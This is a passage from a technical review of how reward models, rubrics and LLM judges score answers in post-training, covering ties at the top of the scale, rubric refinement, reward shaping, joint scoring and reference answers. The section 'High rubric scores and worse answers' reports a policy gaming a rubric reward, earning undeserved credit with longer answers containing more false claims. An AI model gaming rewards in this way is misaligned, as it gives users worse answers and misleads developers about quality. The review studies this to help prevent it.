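The theorem does not cover ties because it assumes the reward model spreads its scores evenly over the whole range. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that its exact solution is likewise only an approximation when rewards are tied, as can happen when the reward is the share of software tests passed.

The formula for the best-balanced policy still applies to ties. When the penalty is very weak, the policy gives only the answers with the highest reward. If the reward model ranks everything correctly, the win rate approaches 100%. If it gives the whole best half the same score, the policy samples from that half in the original proportions, and its win rate approaches 75%. If it reverses the order of the best half, the policy gives a middling answer, and its win rate approaches 50%.

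A tie at the top therefore does half as much damage as a reversal in this extreme case. With a tie, the win rate rises to 75% and stays there, because the policy gains nothing by moving further, whereas with a reversal it rises and then falls, as in the table. Stopping training early can avoid much of the harm from a reversal, but it does not help with a tie.

### Rubrics that separate great answers from good ones

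A reward model needs examples of the best answers to rank them correctly, but the policy rarely produces any. Developers can take examples from a stronger model, but the reward model may then learn that model's style instead of what makes its answers good. *Chasing the Tail* proposes using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. An answer's reward is the share of the total weight that it earns. Style has less influence on this reward because each criterion concerns something specific.

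Two great answers can still get the same score. In one of the paper's examples, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. After a model added a criterion for the scan and made some other changes, the scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

The method repeats this step:

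1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A model scores a pool of candidate answers with the current rubric and selects the top two.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for what distinguishes those two answers, and adds or rewrites criteria to capture it.
4. The process returns to step 2 with the new rubric.

The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO. They compared rubrics refined on "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on "great" answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on a diverse pool from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. The last two columns show scores out of 100 on professional tests with criteria written by experts.

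| Training | General prompts, win % | Chatbot Arena prompts, win % | Health, win % | Finance, win % | Health test | Finance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Imitating great answers | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 22.2 |
| First rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
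| Refined on 1 great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 35.1 | 30.2 |

Refining rubrics on great answers worked better than refining them on good ones in every column, and using more pairs helped further. Diversity added little except in health. In longer training runs on health and finance, performance peaked early and then fell quickly with the first rubric and with rubrics refined on a single pair. Rubrics refined on several diverse pairs delayed that decline until late in training.

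GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. The researchers used one model for both tasks so that disagreement between two models would not obscure the effect of the candidate answers. Scores on the professional tests, which do not depend on GPT-4.1's preferences in the same way, also improved.

The evidence that accuracy on strong answers caused the improvement is weaker. Refinement raised the rubrics' low accuracy on pairs of strong answers by up to 9 points, but it also raised their accuracy on pairs of weak answers from 66.2% to as much as 69.8%. The rubrics that produced the best policy were more accurate on weak answers but slightly less accurate on strong ones (47.9% against 49.2%) than rubrics refined on four great but less diverse pairs.

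The researchers also trained ordinary reward models on health answers. Training on the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for training on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the health test score unchanged. This suggests that great answers alone do not make an ordinary reward model more accurate among the best answers, at least with 5,000 prompts. Other projects have successfully trained reward models on other models' answers, using up to 20 million examples.

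### When every answer meets the rubric

A rubric also has a ceiling, because two answers that meet every criterion get the same score. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training models to write research reports, includes a deliberately extreme example. The prompt asks for a comprehensive survey of retrieval-augmented generation, but the initial rubric's only criterion is that the answer should mention the first paper on the technique, so a single sentence could earn full marks.

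Longer rubrics postpone the problem. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible measure of true quality has no correlation with it, though the proof does not show that anyone would care about that measure. In practice, according to *EvoRubrics* (2026), a rubric may be so strict early in training that every answer scores low, and later so many answers meet it that it no longer separates them.

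Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B to write both answers and the rubrics for them, while a smaller model did the scoring. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups of eight answers, all eight got the same reward. Nearly all of these ties were near the top of the scale. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

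When a group of answers receives nearly equal rewards, the RACE method first checks whether the answers differ. If they are nearly identical, RACE discards the group, since equal rewards are reasonable. If they differ, it attributes the similar rewards to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If rewards stay high and nearly equal, training switches from the policy to the rubric writer, which is rewarded for criteria that widen the score gap between the stored answers.

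The trained policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the best earlier method, which switches on a fixed schedule, and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues put RACE on a fixed schedule, its average fell to 71.3, so the timing of the switch seems to matter. However, these benchmarks mostly test math, code and knowledge, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy learned to write excellent open-ended answers. Late in training, about a quarter of groups still tied.

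RACE can also reward the rubric writer for meaningless distinctions. When two stored answers have the same score, RACE uses a fixed rule to decide which one counts as better, then rewards the rubric writer for criteria that agree with that rule. About 5% of the pairs that Chen and colleagues examined were ties or near-ties, so the effect is probably small. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) avoids relying on old scores by rewarding criteria linked to a correct final answer, but this works only for questions that have one.

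*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes less of the rubric, replacing only criteria that all eight answers fully meet. Those criteria add the same amount to every score, so they have no effect on GRPO's advantages. In one example, eight video scripts all contained the elements that the user wanted, so *RARE* replaced that criterion with one about whether the plot explained its clues. One script scored zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

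Tian and colleagues tried three kinds of replacement criteria, which rewarded a desired quality, penalized a flaw seen in the current answers, or mixed the two. They scored the resulting scripts on 12 fixed criteria.

| Rubric used in training | Average script score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 72.0 |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacements mix both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements penalize observed flaws | 75.8 |

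GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the final scripts, so the human check is important. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three judgments of each pair. The majority preferred the script from the flaw-based method in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

Some new criteria also stop separating scripts. In 78.2% of updates, the flaw-based replacements restored differences between scripts that had previously tied. But Tian and colleagues followed 846 of these criteria into the next round of training, and 24.5% no longer separated the new scripts because all eight met them.

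Changing a rubric too much may be harmful. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that revise rubrics more freely, including the one from *DR Tulu*, and both did worse than fixed rubrics. As *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out, changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may only reflect a different standard. A separate, fixed set of criteria, like the 12 for the scripts, solves this as long as scores on it don't reach a ceiling.

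### High rubric scores and worse answers

A policy can exploit a rubric long before it meets every criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a fixed rubric for each prompt. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which criteria each answer met. Three leading models from different companies then checked those decisions.

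Training with the weak judge increasingly taught the policy to earn credit it did not deserve. Among the medical criteria that the policy newly earned credit for, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Common grading errors included giving credit when an answer met only half of a criterion and treating an implied claim as stated.

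A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The table shows how their ratings changed without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

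| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including content. Criteria for content to include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

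Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, since they did not retrain the model with different weights. All the checkers were AI models, and each setup had only one training run. Still, the explanation fits Tian and colleagues' finding that criteria aimed at flaws worked best. It also implies that a developer can't rely on the ceiling as a warning sign, because the answers got worse while still failing more than half of the inclusion criteria.

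This matters for the health results in *Chasing the Tail* because the health test is itself a rubric, and about three quarters of its weight goes to content an answer should include. The win rates are better evidence, since GPT-4.1 compared the answers without a rubric and was told to ignore length.

### The case for flattening the top

If high rewards are often wrong, a developer can instead limit how much the policy gains from them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary rewards overstate small improvements to answers that are already very good. Suppose one answer beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person might hardly notice the difference, but in the Bradley-Terry model their rewards are 2.31 apart. At a β of 1, training therefore multiplies the second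 answer's probability relative to the first by about ten.

They start from a different goal, which is to give answers that are "good", meaning better than a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an answer is good as σ(reward − reference reward). The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by this number, or by a power of it that depends on β. Working backwards through the formula for the best-balanced policy gives the reward that produces this result:

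new reward = log σ(reward − reference reward)

Far below the reference, this log-sigmoid reward rises one point for every point of the original reward. Above the reference, it flattens and never exceeds zero. Training then increases the relative probability of the 99.9% answer by a factor of only about 1.01.

Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model, PaLM 2 XXS, to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's own answers to each prompt. The new reward led to higher win rates than the original at every distance from the starting policy. The model also relied less on tricks that raise reward, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Fewer of its answers had very low rewards, because the policy gained more from improving those than from improving good ones.

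Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(reward − reference reward) without the logarithm. This sigmoid reward stays between 0 and 1 and is steepest when an answer is about as good as the reference. They trained Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model, with PPO and compared several rewards. The table shows how often each trained model beat the starting model, adjusted for length, so 50% means no improvement.

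| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| From a reward model that averages five others | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Training on the original reward ruined the model, and the sigmoid reward prevented this. In a separate test, lowering a simple cap on the reward also improved the win rate. But a limit alone is not enough. Clipping failed completely, possibly because its limits moved with the average and so could rise along with the policy's rewards. The log-sigmoid reward, which had worked well for Wang and colleagues, prevented the worst of the damage but produced no improvement.

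The sigmoid reward is better at preventing collapse than at raising the best result a policy can reach. Fu and colleagues report that it had a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). Its main benefit was keeping the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to choose when to stop training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the original reward caused no collapse, and the sigmoid had no clear advantage.

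The benefit was also smaller with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid mainly helps PPO's baseline model, which GRPO does not have. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which may undo part of the flattening.

### When the two recommendations conflict

*Chasing the Tail* recommends separating the best answers more clearly, while the log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards deliberately bring their rewards closer together. Whether they conflict depends on where the flattening begins. Take the good and excellent answers from the start of this section, with starting probabilities of 20% and 2%, and suppose that their rewards are 2.31 apart. At a β of 1, the log-sigmoid reward gives these results:

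| Reference answer | Good answers for each excellent one |
|---|---|
| None (original reward) | 1.0 |
| Much worse than both (the good answer beats it 99% of the time) | 9.9 |
| As good as the good answer | 5.5 |
| As good as the excellent answer | 1.8 |

A low reference makes the result almost the same as a tie, while a reference as good as the excellent answer preserves most of the difference. Wang and colleagues warn that the reward levels off too early if the reference is too low, and that a reference set too high has no effect. They recommend a level that the model can reach and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. A reference based on the starting model's answers may meet both conditions at first but become too low as the policy improves.

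Flattening high rewards is a mistake when they are rare and correct. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the policy to raise its chance of exceeding every possible reward level, which gives rare high scores more influence. In four settings, this helped most when high-scoring answers were rare or when training was drawn towards a common but mediocre behavior. A policy that rarely gives excellent answers meets the first condition, provided the reward model scores those answers highly.

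The earlier comparison of ties and reversals gives a rough rule for when to flatten the top half. When the penalty is very weak, flattening raises the win rate from 50% to 75% if the top half is reversed, and lowers it from 100% to 75% if the top half is correctly ranked. If those are the only possibilities, flattening helps on average only when a reversal is more likely than a correct ranking. The rule understates the case for flattening because it covers only answers that the starting policy already gives. During training, a policy may find new answers that the reward model has never seen and badly overrates, and flattening reduces the reward it gains from them.

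To apply the rule, a developer can have trusted raters compare pairs of the policy's highest-scoring answers and check how often the reward model agrees with them. The check should count ties and reversals separately. If ties count as errors, as in *Chasing the Tail*, 40% accuracy on strong answers could mean that the rubric orders most pairs wrongly, in which case flattening would help. It could also mean that the rubric ties most pairs and usually orders the rest correctly, in which case it needs more criteria.

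## Scoring with comparisons, reference answers and finer scales

A developer can separate tied answers by adding criteria to the rubric, or by keeping the same criteria and changing how the judge scores. Showing the judge several answers together, or giving it a correct answer, may help it detect differences it would otherwise miss. A finer scale helps when the judge detects a difference but the existing scale is too coarse to record it.

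### Scoring a group of answers together

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Group Relative Reward Model, a judge that scores all the candidate translations of a text at once. It is designed for GRPO, which learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. In one example, translations of a headline say that Afghan democracy depends on women's "political status", "political role" or "political clout". A judge that scores one translation at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

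GRRM scores a group in four steps:

1. It reads the source text and all the candidate translations.
2. It writes an analysis comparing them.
3. It ranks them, with ties allowed.
4. It gives each one a score that agrees with the ranking.

To train it, the researchers took about 18,800 Chinese and English examples and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score two to four translations of each, together. About half of the groups included a human translation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first learned to imitate these judgments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for agreeing with Gemini:

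reward = share of pairs in the right order + average credit for the gaps between scores

A gap between two scores earns full credit if it matches Gemini's, 0.6 if it is one point off, 0.2 if it is two points off, and nothing if it is further off. If the scores contradict the model's own ranking, the whole reward is zero.

Suppose Gemini scores three translations 9, 7 and 7, and GRRM scores them 8, 7 and 6. GRRM gets two of the three pairs right but splits a tie, so it gets 0.67 for order. It gets 0.6, 1 and 0.6 for the gaps between scores, an average of 0.73, which makes the total 1.40 out of 2. Scores of 6, 5 and 4 would get the same total, so this stage of training teaches the model how far apart translations are but not how good they are.

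### Fewer top scores and better rankings

Yang and colleagues measured the saturation rate of two large models on seven test sets, with the models scoring translations separately and then together.

| Judge | One at a time | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

Gemini's remaining saturation may do little harm. Six of the test sets used groups of two to four translations, with an average of 3.4. If a judge gave the top score to exactly one translation in every group, the saturation rate would be about 29%, without any ties for the top score within a group.

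The next table shows how often each judge ranked a pair of translations correctly. The ordinary translations come from five sets with human ratings. The difficult ones involve idioms, slang and technical terms, and each pair consists of an expert's translation and the best of a model's four translations.

| Judge | Scoring | Ordinary translations | Difficult translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one at a time | 57.2% | 51.3% |
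| Gemini 2.5 Pro | together | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one at a time | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | together | 64.9% | 81.8% |
| Small judge trained on single scores | one at a time | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| GRRM | together | 62.5% | 73.9% |
| Small Bradley-Terry reward model | one at a time | 62.8% | 58.8% |

These figures count a wrongly declared tie as an error, so joint scoring could have improved them just by breaking ties. That can explain at most part of Gemini's gain on the difficult translations. Even if all its failures there had been ties, settling them by coin flip would have raised its accuracy only to 75.6%, well short of the 88.9% it reached with joint scoring. Scoring the two translations together must have helped it detect errors.

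On ordinary translations, however, the Bradley-Terry reward model did as well as GRRM while scoring one translation at a time. It learned from pairs and produces decimal scores, which rarely tie. An ordinary reward model may therefore provide much of the benefit of joint scoring on such translations, and it uses less compute because it doesn't write an analysis.

The result for difficult translations is also a best case, because every pair included an expert's work. When GRRM trains a translator, the group contains only the translator's own attempts. If all of them mistranslate the same idiom, comparing them won't expose the mistake.

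### Translators trained on joint scores

The researchers then used several rewards to train translation models with GRPO, all starting from the same small model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored their translations out of 100, using a human translation as a reference. BLEURT is an older automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages | Difficult, to English | Difficult, to Chinese |
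|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| Small judge, single scores | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

GRRM came first in every column, but the largest gaps arose because the translators trained on single scores and on Bradley-Terry rewards had learned to write English when the task called for another language, and their judges did not penalize it. A simple language check might have prevented this. Translation into English is a fairer test of joint scoring, and there GRRM led single scores by 0.9 points on ordinary texts and 3.0 on difficult ones.

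A version of the GRRM translator trained on more language pairs roughly matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on the difficult texts, with DeepSeek-R1 itself as the judge. Two newer judges also scored this version above SeedX-PPO, a specialized translation model of similar size.

During training, rewards from the single-score judge rose quickly and leveled off near the maximum, while GRRM's rose slowly and kept fluctuating. An early plateau near the maximum is a warning sign, but the slow rise in GRRM's rewards is a poor measure of progress. GRRM's scores depend on the group, so if all the translations improve equally, the average need not change.

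### Scores without a common level

Joint scores are not comparable across prompts. A translation that scores 9 in a weak group may be worse than one that scores 6 in a strong group. This does not matter for GRPO, but it rules out pass marks and pooling answers across prompts. When Yang and colleagues compared whole translation systems, they went back to scoring one translation at a time and included a human translation in the prompt to keep the judge's scores consistent.

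They acknowledge that the best translation in a bad group may still get a high score. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) limits this problem on tasks where software can check the answers, by jointly ranking only those that pass. If the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, they get 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which become +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 after subtracting the average. If all four tie, each gets zero. The method needs a reliable check that answers meet the minimum standard, which open-ended tasks often lack.

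The judge also adapts its scores to the group. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the judge can score differences in style when there are no serious errors. But a small difference in style may then produce the same score gap as a mistranslation in another group. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not undo this, because the judge would already have widened the gap.

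GRRM may also rank groups of more than four less accurately, because it was trained on groups of up to that size. But larger groups help GRPO avoid complete ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests four to eight answers for training on rankings and warns that lists of more than 16 mostly add noise, though it gives no data for this.

A developer can also limit comparisons to the judge's training. *IRPM* (2026) has a judge write several critiques and scores for a preferred answer and for a rejected one, then rewards each score according to how it compares with the other answer's scores. The trained judge scores one answer at a time, so it can handle any number of answers, but it can't use a better answer to help spot errors in a worse one.

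### Giving the judge the correct answer

A reference answer provides that contrast even when every answer in the group is wrong. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured the effect with 1,500 questions from three benchmarks. For each question, four small open models rated one correct answer and one wrong answer from 1 to 5, first without the correct answer in the prompt and then with it.

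| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

Without help, the judges compressed the scale from both ends. The correct answer moved the two averages in opposite directions and doubled the gap.

Part of the increase came from the design of the test. The correct answer was identical to the reference, so the judges only had to recognize a copy. The instructions also changed, from rating how truthful an answer was to rating how consistent it was with the reference. The fall in the ratings of wrong answers, which accounts for 0.72 of the 1.71 points, is better evidence, but those judges also had an easier task than usual because the audit included only right and wrong answers, whereas real answers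 are often partly right.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested reference answers on more realistic work, using two collections of model answers that people had scored. Adding a reference answer labeled 5 out of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the judges' scores, depending on the judge and the collection. With that reference, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at or near the highest level of any prompt tested.

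Judges can still be lenient when they have reference answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models the correct answers to 600 very hard exam questions and asked whether a model's answers matched. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, but about 68% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. This accuracy is somewhat inflated, because an answer was labelled correct or incorrect whenever at least 90% of the judges' own verdicts agreed.

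### When an answer is better than the reference

A reference answer can create a new ceiling. Under the instructions that Guerra and colleagues used, an answer that fully agrees with the reference gets a 5, and so does one that also adds a valuable insight. An answer that corrects an error in the reference contradicts it, so under the same instructions it should get a 1.

Answers C and D from the opening section have true qualities of 4.8 and 5.6. A judge that rates agreement with a reference has no reason to score D higher than C if C is the reference, but can mark C down for what it lacks if D is the reference. A developer who wants to separate good answers from excellent ones therefore needs excellent references, and has to replace them as the policy improves.

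*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that when reference answers were labeled with scores from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen judges tended to give other answers a similar score. The researchers first noticed this while evaluating a financial assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. Labeling the reference as a 5 avoided that pull but, unlike a 4, left no higher score for better answers.

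Joint scoring can avoid this dilemma. If the judge scores the reference as an unlabeled candidate in the group, another answer can rank above it. The judge must then be able to recognize the better answer, and it can no longer rely on the reference being correct. GRRM's training already included groups with a human translation among the candidates.

### When a longer scale adds information

The simplest way to get a finer score is to ask for one out of 100 instead of 5 or 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried this by having ten models rate 501 sentences for sentiment (how positive they were) and 521 for toxicity. The reference score for each sentence was the average rating from 10 people for sentiment or 15 for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers converted all the models' scores to that scale before calculating their average error.

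| Scale in the prompt | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The finer scales had smaller errors, and rounding explains nearly all of the gain over the 1-to-7 scale. If errors follow a bell curve, rounding the 0-to-100 scores to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would raise the average error from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity. The actual errors on the 1-to-7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. The judges could evidently distinguish sentences more finely than seven grades allowed, but the 0-to-100 scale did not otherwise improve their judgment.

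This helps explain why Li and colleagues, whose raters could use fractions, found no benefit from longer scales. The best range also varied by task. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–100 scale for judging whether sentences had similar meanings (0.928), but on the 0–10 scale for rating chatbot answers (0.570). Each task had only 25 items, so small differences between scales are not reliable.

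A finer scale adds noise when the judge can't make finer distinctions, as with many of the 12 judges that Girrbach and colleagues moved from a 5-point scale to a 10-point one. After netting out changes in both directions, the share of newly separated pairs that were ordered correctly exceeded 60% for only three judges (Llama 3 70B, Selene 70B and GLM-4 32B) and was 50% or less for five others.

A scale's numbering can also bias a judge's scores. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0 for toxicity, that score converts to a 4 out of 7. Prompts that explained what the scores meant reduced the error.

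### Scores from the judge's probabilities

A judge can have a finer opinion than the number it writes. Before writing a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including each number on the scale. The probability-weighted score is the average of the numbers, each weighted by its probability:

weighted score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Suppose a judge gives C a 30% chance of a 4 and a 70% chance of a 5, and gives D chances of 10% and 90%. The most likely score for both is 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.7 and 4.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that taking the most likely score can hide such differences, while taking the average can reveal them. The average can still miss some differences, since a judge certain of a 3 and one split evenly between 1 and 5 both produce an average of 3.

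The method depends on the judge being unsure. If a lenient judge is certain that both C and D deserve a 5, both get a weighted score of 5, and the ceiling effect again hides any difference between them.

Written reasoning tends to remove this uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that after a model reasoned step by step, it often put most of its probability on one score, so the average was close to the most likely score. For judges scoring one answer at a time on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning improved accuracy by 6.5 points when the average was used as the score and by 1.4 points when the most likely score was used.

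That creates a conflict on hard tasks, where a judge may need to work through the answer before scoring it. A developer can have the judge reason several times and average the scores, but this multiplies the cost. Repeated scores vary enough for an average to be useful. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent gave theirs 40–50% of the time.

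Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with two other ways of getting a score from a judge model. In the first, they asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the second, they used a probe, a simple formula trained to predict quality from the judge's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it prepares to write a score. The table shows the average share of pairs that each method ordered correctly on ten test sets, with ties between whole-number scores settled by coin flip.

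| Judge | Whole numbers, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting scores by the judge's probabilities, which replaces tied whole numbers with decimals, recovered real distinctions for three judges and improved their accuracy by 4 to 6 points. It made Qwen3 14B worse, and it failed completely with Prometheus, which didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. When the methods ranked 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, Qwen's weighted scores had a correlation of −0.15 with GPT-5 Mini's ranking, compared with 0.40 for its whole-number scores.

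Probes worked for both judges that weighting had harmed, so those judges had useful information that their probabilities did not reflect. But a probe needs access to the model's internals and examples to learn from, and its results can vary between benchmarks. Phi-4's probe ordered 88% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the model's weighted scores, but only 76% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 89% for the weighted scores.

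None of these methods clearly improved the level of the scores. For Selene, Llama and Phi-4, weighted scores correlated with reference ratings about as well as whole numbers did, at around 0.6. The probability of "yes" had a lower correlation, 0.52 or 0.53, because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Girrbach and colleagues argue that developers can fix the calibration of such scores by shifting and stretching them, without changing the order of the answers. This can move scores to the right part of the scale, but it can't make meaningless decimal differences informative.

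### Rubric order, labels and longer prompts

Small changes to the prompt can shift a score, which limits how precise it can be. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* kept the answers and criteria the same but listed the five grades in a different order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the results for a large and a small judge on one collection of answers.

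| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o, scores changed | GPT-4o, correlation with people | Qwen3-8B, scores changed | Qwen3-8B, correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Grades listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Grades in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

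Listing the grades from 5 to 1 changed almost half of the small judge's scores, yet their correlation with people's scores rose slightly. Many of the changed scores must have been close calls that the order of the list decided. The paper recommends unusual formats, such as descending order or letters, but the gains were small and differed between judges. A safer conclusion is that developers should choose one format and keep using it, because scores from two formats are not directly comparable.

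The effect of longer prompts in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study depended on the task. For toxicity, explaining each grade and adding examples reduced the average error from 0.68 to 0.50, partly by correcting the misunderstanding of the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, it made almost no difference. On the exam questions, longer prompts mainly made the judges stricter. Each row below covers 12,000 verdicts, and the two kinds of error are calculated from the published rates.

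| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with principles and steps | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but caused 150 wrong rejections. Like the harsh instruction for judging research proposals, it mainly raised the standard for acceptance. In most comparisons, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the scale, and no model was always best. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten in four of the toxicity setups and ninth in two others.

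### Costs and new errors

Showing a judge more text gives it more to be influenced by. Raters may favor whichever answer comes first, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends shuffling the order. Eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so when a judge scores all eight together, a developer can test only a sample of those orders.

The quality of the other answers can also change a score. In a separate experiment, Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answers with and without seeing answers attributed to six other people. On questions about common misconceptions, four of six judges tended to give lower ratings when the other answers were all right and higher ratings when they were all wrong. Human raters show a similar contrast effect. Mistral-7B did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. None of these judges was told to rank the answers, so a joint judge may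 behave differently, but a developer should not assume that an answer's score is independent of the answers shown with it.

The table compares the methods for a group of eight answers to one prompt.

| Method | Judgments needed | Other requirements | Same level across prompts? | Main new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | none | no | preferences that contradict one another |
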